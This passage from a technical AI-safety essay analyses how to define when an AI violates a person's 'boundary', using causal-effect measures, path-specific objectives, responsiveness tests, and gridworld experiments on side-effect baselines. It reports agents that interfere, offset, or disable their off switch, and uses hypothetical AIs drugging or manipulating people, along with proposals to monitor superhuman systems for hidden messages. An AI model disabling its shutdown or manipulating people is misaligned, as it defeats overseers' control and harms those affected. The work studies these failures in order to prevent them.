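| Total | $V_1 - V_0 = 1 - 0$ | 1 |
| Controlled direct, without the message | $V_{1,0} - V_{0,0} = 0 - 0$ | 0 |
| Controlled direct, with the message | $V_{1,1} - V_{0,1} = 1 - 0$ | 1 |
| Natural direct (the drug) | $V_{1,P_0} - V_0 = 0 - 0$ | 0 |
| Natural indirect (the message) | $V_{0,P_1} - V_0 = 0 - 0$ | 0 |

The act changed her mind completely, yet the natural effects of the drug and the message are both zero. Pearl describes a case with the same structure, in which a patient takes aspirin only if treated, and the treatment helps him only if he takes aspirin. Pearl concludes that the treatment has no natural direct effect on this patient.

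But the person did receive the message, so we could instead hold the message fixed as received and ask what would have happened without the drug. She would have refused, so the effect of the drug is $V_{1,P_1} - V_{0,P_1} = 1 - 0 = 1$. The arrows, mechanisms and events are the same as before, but the verdict is reversed. *Defining and Estimating Intervention Effects for Groups that will Develop an Auxiliary Outcome* counts both calculations as natural direct effects, since it allows the intermediate variable to be held at its level under either action.

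Pearl proved that the total effect of going from $d^*$ to $d$ equals the indirect effect of that change minus the direct effect of the reverse change. Here the indirect effect, through the message, is 0 and the direct effect of reversing the drug is −1, so the total is $0 - (-1) = 1$. The theorem also holds with the two kinds of effect exchanged. We can therefore assign the whole outcome to either the drug or the message and get the correct total.

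Holding the message as it was seems better in this example, because it attributes the outcome to the drug. It does worse when either influence would have been enough. Suppose the message is a soothing recording, and the AI plays it while injecting a sedative. Either would have sent the person to sleep on its own. The sedative's effect is 0 if the recording is held as it was, because she would have fallen asleep anyway, and 1 if the recording is held as it would have been under inaction. A designer who always holds the message as it was would therefore clear any AI that accompanies its injections with a recording that is enough to send the person to sleep.

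The two methods can also differ in degree. In the savings example, suppose the message reaches the person 80% of the time if the AI acts. If the AI doesn't act, the message still reaches her 10% of the time, because a swindler sometimes sends the same one. Acting raises the chance that she agrees from 0 to 0.8. The natural direct effect is an average of the controlled effects, weighted by how likely each message is. The drug's effect is 0.1 with the weights from inaction and 0.8 with the weights from action.

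The disagreement disappears if the effects of the drug and the message add up, so that each milligram has the same effect whatever she reads. The model then determines the effect per milligram without a reference, but not the effect of a particular dose, because someone has to choose which dose to measure from. But drugs that act on the mind usually change how a person responds to messages.

A causal diagram shows whether a forbidden path exists, but even with the mechanisms and actual events filled in, it doesn't show how much that path contributed to the outcome.

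### Ways around a fixed reference

One could compute the reference from what the AI actually did instead of fixing it in advance. Sani, Lee and Shpitser (2020), in *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects Defined by Shift Interventions*, study such comparisons, including how readmissions would change if every patient stayed in intensive care one day longer. For an AI that sets a dose, the reference could be a slightly smaller dose, though someone has to choose how much smaller. For a yes-or-no decision, there are only four possible rules for computing the reference. One returns the actual decision, which leaves nothing to compare. Two always return the same decision, so they are fixed references. The fourth returns the opposite decision, so leaving her alone counts as an influence just as drugging her does, which is also true of the rules over all alternatives.

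Another option is to average over references. Gabriel Schamberg and colleagues, whose 2019 paper is also called *Direct and Indirect Effects*, compare an act with the "course of nature", meaning what the cause would have been if nobody had intervened. They measure natural effects in bits. Information flow cannot do this, because it can isolate the drug only by fixing the message from outside. The strength of an arrow doesn't work either, because Janzing and colleagues require that if a set of arrows has zero strength, so does each arrow in it, which doesn't fit a pill whose two effects cancel.

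To find the direct effect of an act, Schamberg and colleagues hold the message that the act produces fixed and let the rest of the cause vary with its natural frequencies. For an AI that acts on half of all days, acting in the savings example has a direct effect of 1 bit and not acting has a direct effect of 0, as one would want. In the lullaby example the values are reversed. Injecting the person scores 0, because the recording would have sent her to sleep anyway, and leaving her in silence without a sedative scores 1 bit. The measure also has the problem with frequencies, since the natural frequencies of an AI's decision are set by what the AI usually does.

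Even after someone has chosen a reference, a natural effect may be impossible to measure. Pearl explains that we can't find out how much aspirin an untreated patient would take under treatment without treating him, and then he is no longer untreated. Assumptions about independence often solve this, but not always. Suppose that the drug makes the person drowsy, and that drowsiness makes her read less carefully and also makes her more inclined to agree. We want to count the effect of drowsiness on her inclination to agree, but not its effect through her reading. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) gives the condition that no variable affected by the action may influence the outcome both along a path we count and along one we leave out. Drowsiness violates this condition, and statisticians call such a variable a recanting witness. The person would have to be drowsy on one path and alert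 on the other, and no experiment can put her in both states at once. It is also unclear whether reading still counts as a permitted path once the AI has drugged the reader.

### What the AI has reason to control

A designer may care less about the amount of influence than about whether the AI gains by it. Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive for this purpose. An agent has one over a variable $X$ if its expected reward would change when $X$ alone responds to a different decision:

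$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U]$$

Here $U$ is the total reward, and $X_d$ is the value that $X$ would take under decision $d$. The inequality must hold for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, given what the agent observes. Everitt and colleagues point out that this corresponds to a natural indirect effect through $X$. The effect is measured relative to the agent's own optimal policy.

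However, checking a diagram for such incentives requires no reference. A diagram with a single decision allows an instrumental control incentive over $X$ exactly when it contains a directed path from the decision through $X$ to the reward. "Allows" means that some choice of mechanisms would create the incentive, though the actual mechanisms may not. The test doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, so it can't show that an AI has more to gain from the drug than from the message.

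It also tests variables rather than arrows. In the drug model, suppose the AI benefits from what the person does next, so that its reward depends on $A$. The path $D \to V \to A$ then gives it a possible incentive to control her interior. If we remove the bypass $D \to V$, the path $D \to P \to V \to A$ remains, and the test gives the same result for $V$. An honest adviser and a poisoner can both gain from changing her state of mind. To tell them apart, the modeller can add a variable $B$ between $D$ and $V$ for the drug's concentration in her blood. Adding $B$ didn't help distinguish giving the drug from withholding it, but it does distinguish the drug from the message, because only the drug's path passes through $B$.

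*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) shows that the same path test applies to intention, which concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy. An agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a path to its reward. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls Everitt and colleagues' analysis descriptive because it identifies the incentives in a given graph. The 2026 paper instead aims to install incentives in an agent and measure whether its behaviour changes.

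Some training methods change the graph. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, 2025) rewards an agent at each step only for that step, partly through an overseer's approval. Under the path test, an ordinary reinforcement learner may have an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent may have one only over the immediate state and the rewards that follow directly from it. This argument uses no default action, because the method removes later rewards from the agent's objective instead of comparing them with anything. But it separates influences by when they produce reward, and the boundary proposals need to separate them by route. A MONA agent still has an incentive to use a drug that works at once, unless the overseer disapproves, but no longer has one to change someone's mind slowly through honest argument.

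### Training an AI to ignore the drug

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) presents a method that separates influences by causal path. The paper calls part of the world delicate, such as a person's political beliefs, if designers can't easily write a reward for it and an agent that tried to control it could easily do harm. The agent learns to maximize only the part of its reward that doesn't depend on its influence over the delicate part of the world.

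They define this objective relative to three things: the set of paths that count, a policy for the agent's later actions, and a default action $\bar d$. If $B$ is the delicate variable in the drug model, the agent's score for decision $d$ is, apart from a constant,

$$U_{d,\,B_{\bar d}}$$

which is the reward it would receive for $d$ if her blood were as it would have been under $\bar d$. No path then leads from the decision through $B$ to the score, so the graphical test finds no incentive to drug her. That result is the same for every default, but the agent's behaviour isn't.

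For example, suppose the AI in the savings example earns 1 point if the person agrees and loses 0.1 points for acting. If the default is inaction, the training procedure computes every score as if she had no drug in her blood. Acting then scores −0.1 because the message fails, so the AI does not act. If the default is to act, the procedure computes every score as if she had already received the drug. Acting then scores 0.9 because the message succeeds, so the AI acts. The AI has no incentive to drug her in either case, but in the second it drugs her every time as a side effect of sending the message.

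Farquhar and colleagues accept that some defaults are more useful than others, and suggest three ways of estimating what they call the natural distribution of the delicate state:

- A policy baseline simulates how the state would have developed under some trustworthy policy. They consider this the most principled choice.
- A state baseline uses a rule for how the state tends to change from one step to the next.
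- A fixed state holds it at its present or initial value.

The first estimate is the inaction baseline with a chosen policy in place of doing nothing, and the third is the starting-state baseline if the designers use the initial value. Unlike an impact measure, this method uses the baseline only to compute the reward, so the agent has no reason to preserve the delicate state either. Whichever estimate the designers use must not depend on the agent's present action, even indirectly, or the agent will again have an incentive to influence that state.

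The method also reveals baselines in proposals that seem to have none. Everitt and colleagues suggested rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a separate model of the user predicts, rather than the clicks it gets. This removes the path from the posts through the user's changed opinions to the reward. But the model must predict what the user would have clicked on before the recommended posts changed her, so the original user serves as the baseline. Farquhar and colleagues classify this as a fixed-state intervention.

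Farquhar and colleagues illustrate such agents with a small invented world. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way 10, but a person blocks the short way unless the agent pushes her into the river. An ordinary agent pushes her. An agent whose score assumes that she is still on the path gains nothing from the short way, so it takes the long one. But if it acts at random one time in ten, it sometimes pushes her by accident and then takes the short way on purpose, which raises its average reward from 1 to 1.43. Farquhar and colleagues regard this flexibility as mostly desirable, but it would be dangerous in the savings example. If the designers fix $B$ at its present value and the AI meets someone who already has the drug in her blood, acting scores 0.9, so the AI sends the message along with another dose.

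A second experiment uses a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users grow more interested in whatever they see. For the policy baseline, the default was to recommend articles at random. For the state baseline, each user's interest in their favourite topic grew slightly at every step, and for the fixed state, preferences stayed as they were at the start. All three slowed the drift in users' preferences compared with ordinary training, with little loss of accuracy, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. But preferences drifted even when the recommender chose articles at random.

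Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that removing an incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that influence without a motive is unlikely to harm it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already withstand pressure from many directions, but they know of no way to prove it. A patient's bloodstream is surely not stable, since an accidental overdose is as dangerous as a deliberate one. A definition of violation has to cover the accidental overdose too, so it can't treat the absence of an incentive as the absence of a violation.

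Medical examples show why no single default suits every purpose. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure harm by how much better off a person would have been under a default action. They consider two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One cures 60% of patients and does nothing to the rest, while the other cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive, but compared with no treatment, the first harms nobody and the second kills 10% of all patients who take it when they would have recovered without it. Richens and colleagues find it natural to use a placebo as the default when measuring the harm done by a medicine, and standard clinical practice when assessing negligence. A doctor who gives a sugar pill to a patient who needs antibiotics does no harm compared with a placebo, but a great deal compared with standard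 practice. They add that some complicated cases need a measure of harm that depends on the path, which they provide.

### Which paths are permitted?

A causal diagram shows which influences exist, but not which are permitted. In Pearl's example of sex discrimination in hiring, one arrow runs from an applicant's sex directly to the employer's decision, and another path runs through the applicant's qualifications. The employer has to show that the direct arrow is missing, but isn't responsible for the other path. A court separates the two by asking whether the employer would have acted the same if the person's sex had been different and everything else the same. If the law also held employers responsible for unequal qualifications, the path through qualifications would be forbidden too, even though the diagram would be the same.

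The natural direct effect also depends on which group is the reference. If the reference $d^*$ is male and $d$ is female, the effect is the change in the hiring of men if employers treated their applications as though they came from women. The reverse comparison is the change in the hiring of women if employers treated their applications as though they came from men. The two can differ if, for example, employers discriminate only against highly qualified women and fewer women than men are highly qualified.

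Farquhar and colleagues likewise call the choice of what is delicate "a complicated ethical decision". In the drug model, a fixed rule that permits the senses and forbids the bloodstream would not avoid this decision. A patient who consents to an anaesthetic has permitted influence through the bloodstream, and people can object to some kinds of influence through the senses.

The rule is still harder to apply when the AI reaches one person through another. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) considers an AI that suggests treatments for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to a clinician who can override it. If the clinician follows a bad suggestion, the AI has respected her boundary, because it influenced her only through what she saw, but on a simple reading it has crossed the patient's, because the treatment went into his veins.

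Their measure uses three worlds to calculate how much of an action's effect passes through a chosen agent, here the clinician. In the first, the AI suggests the treatment under examination, and the clinician responds. In the second, the AI suggests a reference treatment instead. In the third, the AI again suggests the reference treatment and repeats its later actions from the second world, but the clinician repeats her actions from the first. The clinician-specific effect is the difference in the patient's outcome between the third world and the second.

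A path-specific effect can't express this, because it uses only two worlds. Suppose a clinician ignores the AI's suggestions but takes over whenever the patient becomes critical. A path-specific effect that counts only her response to the suggestion is always zero. But a different treatment may change the patient's condition, which she does respond to, so the clinician-specific effect can be large. In experiments, Triantafyllou and colleagues often attribute much of an action's effect to the behaviour of other agents.

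A second version of the measure uses the treatment the AI actually suggested as the reference, so nobody has to choose a default. Someone still has to name an alternative treatment, and the result will usually depend on which one they name. They must also decide whether influence through the clinician is permitted. For most patients, that would depend on whether the patient had agreed to let her treat them and knew that an AI was advising her.

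## Can a violation be recognised by damage to the person's own decision process?

A patient who agrees to treatment has made a decision, but some drugs would take away her ability to make one. This suggests defining a violation by the condition the AI leaves a person in. Under this definition, the AI has violated her boundary if she no longer responds to what she sees and hears, regardless of how much it influenced her or by what path. This is probably the best case for a definition without a baseline, because an observer can examine how she functions now without imagining what would have happened if the AI had done nothing.

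### A person who stops responding

Suppose a person reads a message telling her whether her dinner is safe ($P = 0$) or spoiled ($P = 1$), and then decides to eat it ($V = 0$) or refuse it ($V = 1$). The cook writes the message, so it doesn't depend on the AI. Without the drug she follows the message, so $V = P$. With the drug she eats whatever she reads, so $V = 0$. In general, a decision $d$ leaves her unresponsive if

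$$\Pr\big(v \mid do(P = p,\, D = d)\big) = \Pr\big(v \mid do(P = p',\, D = d)\big) \quad \text{for all } p, p', v$$

A particular value inside a $do$ usually indicates a baseline, but here $d$ is what the AI actually did. The formula compares the message she received with others, but it treats all messages alike. One could check the formula after the injection by showing her a warning and seeing whether she puts down her fork.

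This test succeeds where several measures of influence failed. An AI that drugs her every day fails every day, because the formula doesn't depend on how often the AI acts. The test also works for a single injection, and an AI that leaves her alone passes. The argument from swapping the names of values doesn't undermine the test either, because the drug changes the mechanism itself.

The words "no longer" cause some difficulty. If an AI says good morning to a patient in a coma, she doesn't respond to anything afterwards, but the greeting didn't cause this. We could require that she responded before the act, which makes her earlier condition the baseline. Or we could require that she would respond under at least one other decision open to the AI, which needs a list of alternatives but doesn't require choosing one as the baseline. The greeting would then not count as a violation, because she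 would have been in the coma without it, but failing to wake her when the AI could do so would count as one.

The responsiveness test also covers only part of what people mean by a violation. *Boundary Violations vs Boundary Dissolution* (2024) separates acts that merely violate a boundary, such as injecting someone with harmless saline, from acts that destroy it, such as injecting a deadly poison. The test detects only the poison. According to the post, preventing destruction is more important, so a test with this gap could still be useful. But a commenter suggests that forcing harmless injections on someone several times a day might eventually amount to destruction.

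Responsiveness also comes in degrees. Channel capacity, which measured the AI's control over the person, can measure how much her state depends on what she reads. If she follows the message nine times in ten, the capacity is 0.531 bits. If a drug reduces that to three times in four, the capacity falls to 0.189 bits. A glass of wine or a bad night's sleep would lower it too, so the designers need a limit, which presumably depends on how responsive she normally is.

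More responsiveness isn't always better, either. A drug that makes her believe everything she reads raises the capacity from 0.531 bits to 1 bit. Conversely, *Protecting agent boundaries* (2024) recommends AI assistants that filter out potentially manipulative information. Such an assistant protects a person by letting fewer messages affect her.

### A drug that reverses every response

A different drug is harder still for the test. It makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done:

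$$V = P \oplus D$$

The symbol $\oplus$ stands for exclusive or, which is 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1. With equally common messages, the two drugs compare as follows:

| Message | No drug | Drug that makes her ignore the message | Drug that reverses her response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The food is safe | Eats | Eats | Refuses |
| The food is spoiled | Refuses | Eats | Eats |
| Information her decision carries about the message | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

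On the reversing drug, she reads the message and acts on it every time, but she eats only spoiled food. Her decision still carries one full bit of information about the message, so she passes the responsiveness test. She also eats on half the days with or without the drug, so someone who saw only whether she ate would notice no change.

The equation doesn't show which mechanism is her own. If we rename the values of both $D$ and $V$, the equation keeps the same form, $V' = P \oplus D'$, so the argument from swapped names does apply here. If we exchange only the values of $D$, the same equation also describes a contrarian who does the opposite of what she reads until a drug makes her compliant. Only someone who already knows how this person decides can tell whether the drug made her contrarian or compliant.

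### Critch's decision rule

Critch's theory seems to contain this knowledge, because it gives each organism a decision rule:

$$r : V \times A \times P \to \Delta(V \times A)$$

Here $\Delta$ means that the rule returns probabilities for the next interior and action. What happens may also depend on the environment, which the rule ignores, so *«Boundaries», Part 3a* introduces a description error to measure how badly the rule predicts the organism. Critch gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Wasserstein distance as examples of such a measure. The Wasserstein distance is how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one set of probabilities into the other, so it requires a distance between any two states of the person. With either measure, the error is zero only if the rule predicts perfectly, and infiltration is then zero as well.

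If we measure the description error by the divergence, it equals the gap in davidad's definition, provided that Critch's rule and davidad's model use the same variables and make the same predictions. It can therefore detect damage that infiltration misses. Suppose the person's rule is to follow the message nine times in ten, but an AI gives her the reversing drug every day, so she follows the message one time in ten. Infiltration is zero because the AI never varies its decision, but the description error is 2.536 bits, or 0.8 by the Wasserstein distance if eating and refusing are one unit apart.

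With the other drug, the average error depends on how often she reads a warning. Suppose the drug makes her eat nine times in ten, whatever the message. If half the messages are warnings, the average error is 1.268 bits. If one in a hundred is a warning, it is 0.025 bits, although she is just as helpless when the warning comes.

These numbers all use the rule she followed before the drug. Critch starts from a family of possible rules and calls one a good fit for a stretch of time if its combined error over that stretch is small. For the days before the reversing drug, the best rule is to follow the message. For the days after, the best rule is to do the opposite most of the time, and that rule has no error. For a stretch with ten days of each, the best single rule is to toss a coin, which gives an error of 0.531 bits on every day, drugged or not. So we can identify the drug as the intrusion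 from the description error only if we fit the rule to the period before it.

Critch's variables cause a further problem because they describe everything in the world, so the drug becomes part of her interior once it is in her blood. A rule detailed enough to cover every chemical condition of her body would also predict her behaviour on the drug, and would err only at the moment the drug went in. After that, she would be following her own rule from an unusual state, as would a corpse, since it also develops predictably from its present condition.

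Critch can exclude the corpse because he defines a living system as one whose decisions keep it going as a system that makes decisions. This might also settle the case of the reversing drug, since someone who eats only spoiled food won't survive long. If a person's own mechanism is the one that keeps itself in existence, we can recognise it without knowing her history. However, the criterion works only where survival is at stake. A drug that reversed her vote or made her fall out of love with her husband might leave her just as likely to survive. One that made a mountaineer timid would improve her chances of survival, yet it would be odd to conclude that the timid mechanism was her own. Critch also warns that a low description error shows only that the rule predicts what the organism will do, not that the organism decides well.

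In Critch's example of two paramecia, Alex and Bailey, the exchange of DNA respects Bailey's boundary because Bailey's rule kept operating and led it to open up. The new DNA will presumably affect how Bailey responds later, so Critch can't require the rule to stay the same, only that the old rule was working when it let the DNA in. But if Alex had first secreted something that reversed Bailey's responses, and Bailey had then opened up, the opening would also have followed from the rule Bailey had at that moment. To call this a violation, we have to refer to the rule Bailey had before meeting Alex.

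### What counts as typical

If davidad's model is a fixed one of normal human functioning, the reversing drug does raise its prediction error. This gives the right verdict, but the model is then the reference. How much it contributes is clearest from the answers he gave when a reader of *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024) asked about a series of everyday acts:

| Act | Does it pierce the boundary? | What davidad compares it with |
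|---|---|---|
| Distracting someone by speaking | Probably not | The "usual flow of information through the senses" |
| Destroying all of someone's food sources | Almost surely not | Nothing; he would add a separate goal of providing food |
| Sealing someone inside her house with concrete | Probably | How well people can typically get from street to street |
| Giving someone food she would have bought anyway | Probably not | The "typical amount of control" over whether to accept |
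| Offering a bad trade to someone who has just seen an advert | Definitely not | Her tendencies if nobody had corrupted them |
| Showing her the advert | Maybe | "Typical in-distribution human interactions" |

In machine learning, "in-distribution" describes inputs like those a model was trained on. Like "typical", the term refers to a set of normal cases, which someone has to choose.

According to davidad, sound and touch aren't fundamentally different, and speech isn't permitted just because it reaches a person through her ears. A sound pierces the boundary if it injures her or otherwise goes beyond the conditions under which the model of a person normally holds, as some unnaturally strong stimuli might. So the senses are a permitted path only within a range set by the model.

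The two tests can disagree when someone's food is destroyed. A starving person eventually stops responding to anything, so the responsiveness test would detect the harm, though late. But a good model of people predicts that they weaken without food, so its prediction error needn't increase. To cover such cases, davidad would give an AI constructive goals, including clean water, sustenance and a breathable atmosphere. A commenter on *Protecting agent boundaries* observes that one could wipe out humanity by blocking the sun without touching anyone's boundary. A reply suggests that destroying food might still violate the boundary of the farmer who owns it.

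The concrete, by contrast, doesn't damage the decision process of the person inside, who reads, thinks and tries the door as well as ever. It does raise the model's error, because its predictions rely on people being able to change their position by walking. But davidad adds that if someone is already effectively imprisoned, more concrete creates no further error and so doesn't pierce her boundary.

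Invented numbers show the effect of that remark. Suppose the model gives a person who sets out for the next street a 99% chance of arriving. Once the house is sealed, she fails every time, and each failure has a surprisal of 6.64 bits under the model. A model that included the concrete would predict the failure, so the gap in surprisal between the two models grows from 0 to 6.64 bits. A second layer leaves the gap at 6.64 bits, so whoever pours it hasn't violated anything. If two AIs seal the house at the same moment, each with enough concrete to hold her, neither adds to the gap, given what the other is doing. The model of typical movement is the same for both layers. The verdicts differ because davidad also compares each act with what would have happened without it, which is a baseline in the original sense.

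He calls advertising a weak point of the concept. An advert is allowed if its effect on decisions resembles that of ordinary human interaction, but he considers existing adverts "already pretty bad". He proposes forbidding autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people, with less capable AIs checking the systems' actions for hidden messages. A reader doubted that this ban was realistic, because states already use such systems against one another. He also proposes a separate criterion for deception, but it would require modelling a person's mental states as beliefs about the world, which he admits isn't entirely accurate.

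What counts as typical also changes over time. If the designers update their model each year to match how people behave, a kind of manipulation that becomes common will also become typical, and the AI may use it. If they never update it, an ordinary conversation thirty years from now may look like an intrusion.

A more serious problem is that many people aren't typical. Suppose the typical person follows the message about her food nine times in ten, but the AI's patient is a contrarian who follows it one time in ten. The model's error for her is 2.536 bits. If the AI secretly gives her the reversing drug, she becomes typical and the error disappears. Under davidad's test, a violation shows up as an increase in error, so drugging her wouldn't count as one. The same would hold for any drug that made an unusual person behave typically. The reference would therefore have to be the individual's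 own way of deciding. Even this would miss some harms. In one commenter's example, Bob hurts Steve by secretly creating and tormenting minds that Steve cares about. Steve never learns of it, so no prediction about his interior gets worse.

### Viruses and nutrients

Another comment in the discussion is about whether a virus violates a cell's boundary by infecting it. Many viruses don't break through the membrane, because the cell lets them in. But a cell also lets in nutrients, and the commenter can't explain the difference without mentioning preferences.

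The virus and the nutrient both arrive from outside, act on the surface and enter through the cell's own machinery, so neither the route nor the decision rule distinguishes them. If the paramecia committed no violation because each opened up in accordance with its rule, then the virus doesn't commit one either. Lakin (2024), in *Agent membranes and causal distance*, writes that a bacterium uses its membrane to keep bad things out and good things in. This is true, but the definition was supposed to explain "good" and "bad". *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* also takes for granted that we know which arrivals are unwelcome when it mentions viruses as leakage.

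Damage to the decision process looks like a better answer. A cell that absorbs sugar carries on as before, whereas many viruses take over the cell's machinery and eventually kill it. An advantage of this test is that it explains the difference in the clearest cases without mentioning preferences. But nutrients change cells too. Bacteria that encounter lactose start to make enzymes to digest it. An infected cell may also stay busy and responsive for some time while it makes copies of the virus, like the woman who attends to every message and does the opposite. To call one change normal metabolism and the other a takeover, we have to know what the cell's machinery is for, or at least what it was doing before.

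The discussion didn't settle the matter. One participant said he no longer wanted to treat piercing a membrane as "a necessarily objective phenomenon", and would rather ask who can best prevent an outcome once people agree to count it as a violation. Another suspected that every definition of a membrane would either leave easy ways to torture or destroy someone without piercing her membrane, or cover so much that people pierced one another's membranes constantly. In the second case, he argued, everything would depend on implied consent and the membrane would make no difference. A reply pointed out that this is only a suspicion, though davidad's verdicts on food and advertising fit the first case.

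### The person's earlier self as a reference

The obvious reference is the person's own mechanism as it was before the AI acted. This requires neither an idle AI nor a typical human for comparison, and someone could in principle observe the mechanism in advance. It also improves on the starting-state baseline, because a mechanism usually changes more slowly than a state. A woman may be hungry in the morning and full in the afternoon but decide about food in the same way both times. With this reference, both the reversing drug and the contrarian's forced cure count as violations.

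Beck and Ramstead offer a way to check whether a mechanism has stayed the same. They argue that two agents whose boundaries have the same statistics also have the same policy, so they are agents of the same type. The reversing drug would show up as a change of type, as long as the statistics record her actions together with the messages that prompted them. However, the comparison shows only that the mechanisms before and after differ, so someone still has to specify that the earlier one was hers.

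A person's earlier decision process is a poor standard for judging damage, because people grow. A commenter on *«Boundaries», Part 3a* notes that a baby develops inside its mother and gradually acquires its own boundaries, and asks whether these are complete at 10, 15 or 20. A reader of *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* asks when a fetus gets its own boundary, and thinks that preferences may have to settle such cases. We would not want an AI to preserve a five-year-old's way of making decisions into adulthood. The boundaries of adult organisms change too. *But life goes on*, a short commentary from 2022, argues that living things continually destroy and rebuild their boundaries, so organisms do not have stable Markov blankets. *Active Inference and Human--Computer Interaction* (2024) quotes the philosophers Kirchhoff and Kiverstein, for whom the boundary of a mind is "negotiable"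 and can move inwards or outwards, and adds that technology can change it.

Learning is harder to accommodate. Suppose the cook has mixed up the labels, so that "safe" now means spoiled, and sends the person a notice saying so. From then on she does the opposite of what the labels say, just as she would on the reversing drug. Let $S_t$ be a switch inside her, which is a memory in one case and a chemical in the other. Her next decision is

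$$V_{t+1} = P_t \oplus S_t$$

in both cases. If the switch is part of her state, her rule never changed, and neither the notice nor the drug damaged it. If it is part of her rule, both did. Most people would treat the memory as part of her state and the drug as damage to her rule, but the equation gives no reason to.

If we appeal to the route again, because the notice came through her eyes and the drug through her blood, the damage test adds nothing, and a notice that lied about the labels would also pass. The true notice helps her avoid spoiled food, while the drug makes her eat it. That difference is surely relevant, but using it brings in what is good for her, and Critch wanted boundaries to be more fundamental than preferences or anything else of that kind.

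Researchers who want AI to follow people's preferences have met the same difficulty. In an example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Alice tells an AI to disregard her initial requests and help her order fast food. The AI can satisfy her best by supporting the habit, though her earlier self might have been horrified and called it manipulation. The paper considers eight ways of defining alignment for people whose preferences change, which differ in how they treat past, present and future preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that people change through drift, choice, transforming experiences and adaptation to oppressive or addictive surroundings. Adding up the preferences of a person's successive selves requires a weight for each, and using only the earlier self gives it all the weight. The paper objects that adding them up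 also ignores what makes these selves one person.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) questions whether there is a finished earlier self to protect, because people form their preferences partly through interaction. If so, a snapshot of a person's preferences from before the AI arrived may misrepresent their longer-term commitments. But the paper warns that an AI that satisfies only people's expressed preferences may have shaped what they want, so using the later self as the baseline doesn't solve the problem.

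The same observed change can also have opposite meanings. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), some participants who judged a series of moral cases relied on fewer features of each case in later sessions. They may have stopped thinking carefully, in which case an AI should follow their earlier judgments, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should follow the later ones. The paper concludes that one has to understand the mechanism behind a change before deciding whether an AI should follow it. That seems right, but one also needs a standard for which mechanisms are legitimate. Bayes' theorem gives at least a partial standard for how evidence should change beliefs, but nothing comparable exists for tastes or loyalties.

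The paramecia suggest a way to keep the earlier self as a reference while letting it change. The earlier mechanism needn't survive, but it must have accepted the change while it was working normally. This would cover someone who decides to study medicine or is persuaded by a doctor to have a vaccine. *Protecting agent boundaries* recommends vaccination as a way to strengthen a person's defences. The condition doesn't cover a baby, who can't agree to grow up, or the many experiences that change adults without their choosing them. And a patient with a high fever may refuse the medicine that would let her think clearly. To set her refusal aside, we have to say that her mechanism wasn't working normally, which requires another reference for what counts as normal.

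Illness is also a difficult case because it often damages the decision process from inside. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* quotes davidad as saying that his plan probably couldn't be used to prevent deaths from cancer. Cancer occurs inside the Markov blanket, so treating it would conflict with preserving the boundary, whereas stopping violence or a pandemic would not. The treatment might count as a repair when measured against the person's earlier mechanism, but this depends on how far back we look. If the reference for a woman of seventy with dementia is how she responded yesterday, a drug that restored her mind would be a violation. If the reference is how she responded at thirty, the drug would be a repair, but so would a drug that gave a healthy woman of seventy the opinions she held at thirty.

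## Do these definitions avoid interference and offsetting?

A definition can classify single acts well and still work badly as a penalty, because an AI penalized for violations will look for ways to reduce the penalty. Researchers found that some baselines gave the agent a reason to interfere, by stopping changes it hadn't caused, and others gave it a reason to offset, by undoing the effects of its own actions. Nobody seems to have tested the boundary definitions in the same way, but the drug model is small enough to do this by hand.

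### The gridworld experiments

The main experiments on baselines are several years old and used very small worlds. Krakovna and colleagues trained a simple reinforcement learner in four gridworlds. Two had conveyor belts, one carrying the sushi and the other the vase. In the third, to take the shortest route to the goal, the agent had to push a box into a corner from which it could never retrieve it. The fourth had an off switch that the agent could disable.

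They combined the starting-state, inaction and stepwise-inaction baselines with relative reachability and two other measures of distance. Attainable utility compares how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals from the current state and from the baseline state. Unreachability, the crudest, measures only how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. Relative reachability and attainable utility each came in two versions, one that counted every difference from the baseline and one that counted only losses.

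Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes. The scores are averages over 20 runs, scaled so that 1 is the behaviour the designers wanted and 0 is the behaviour they feared. For every combination, the experimenters tried eight penalty weights and kept the one that scored best on the designers' true standard, which the agent never saw. A badly chosen weight therefore can't explain the failures. But a designer outside a gridworld has no such score for choosing the weight, so the successes may overstate how well the method would work there.

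In the sushi world, the agent could reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it took the dish off the belt. Without a penalty it scored 0.8, because it mostly left the sushi alone. With the starting-state baseline and either of the two better distance measures, it scored 0, which was worse than having no penalty. The unreachability measure didn't cause interference, but only because the agent could never get back to the starting state, so the penalty was always at its maximum and gave no guidance. With either inaction baseline, the agent scored close to 1.

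In the vase world, the starting-state and stepwise baselines did well with every measure. With the inaction baseline, the result depended on the measure. If relative reachability counted every difference, the agent lifted the vase off, collected its 50 points and put the vase back. If it counted only losses and ignored how long it would take to return to a state, the agent left the vase safe. Lifting the vase was reversible, so it brought no penalty for the agent to offset.

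The same setting did badly with the off switch, though the experimenters report only the starting-state and inaction baselines for that test. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch if relative reachability counted only losses, and left it alone if the measure counted every difference. Presumably an agent that disables its off switch loses no options, so a penalty on losses doesn't apply. A good baseline isn't enough either. In the box world, unreachability failed with all three baselines because pushing the box in any direction was irreversible and so received the same maximum penalty.

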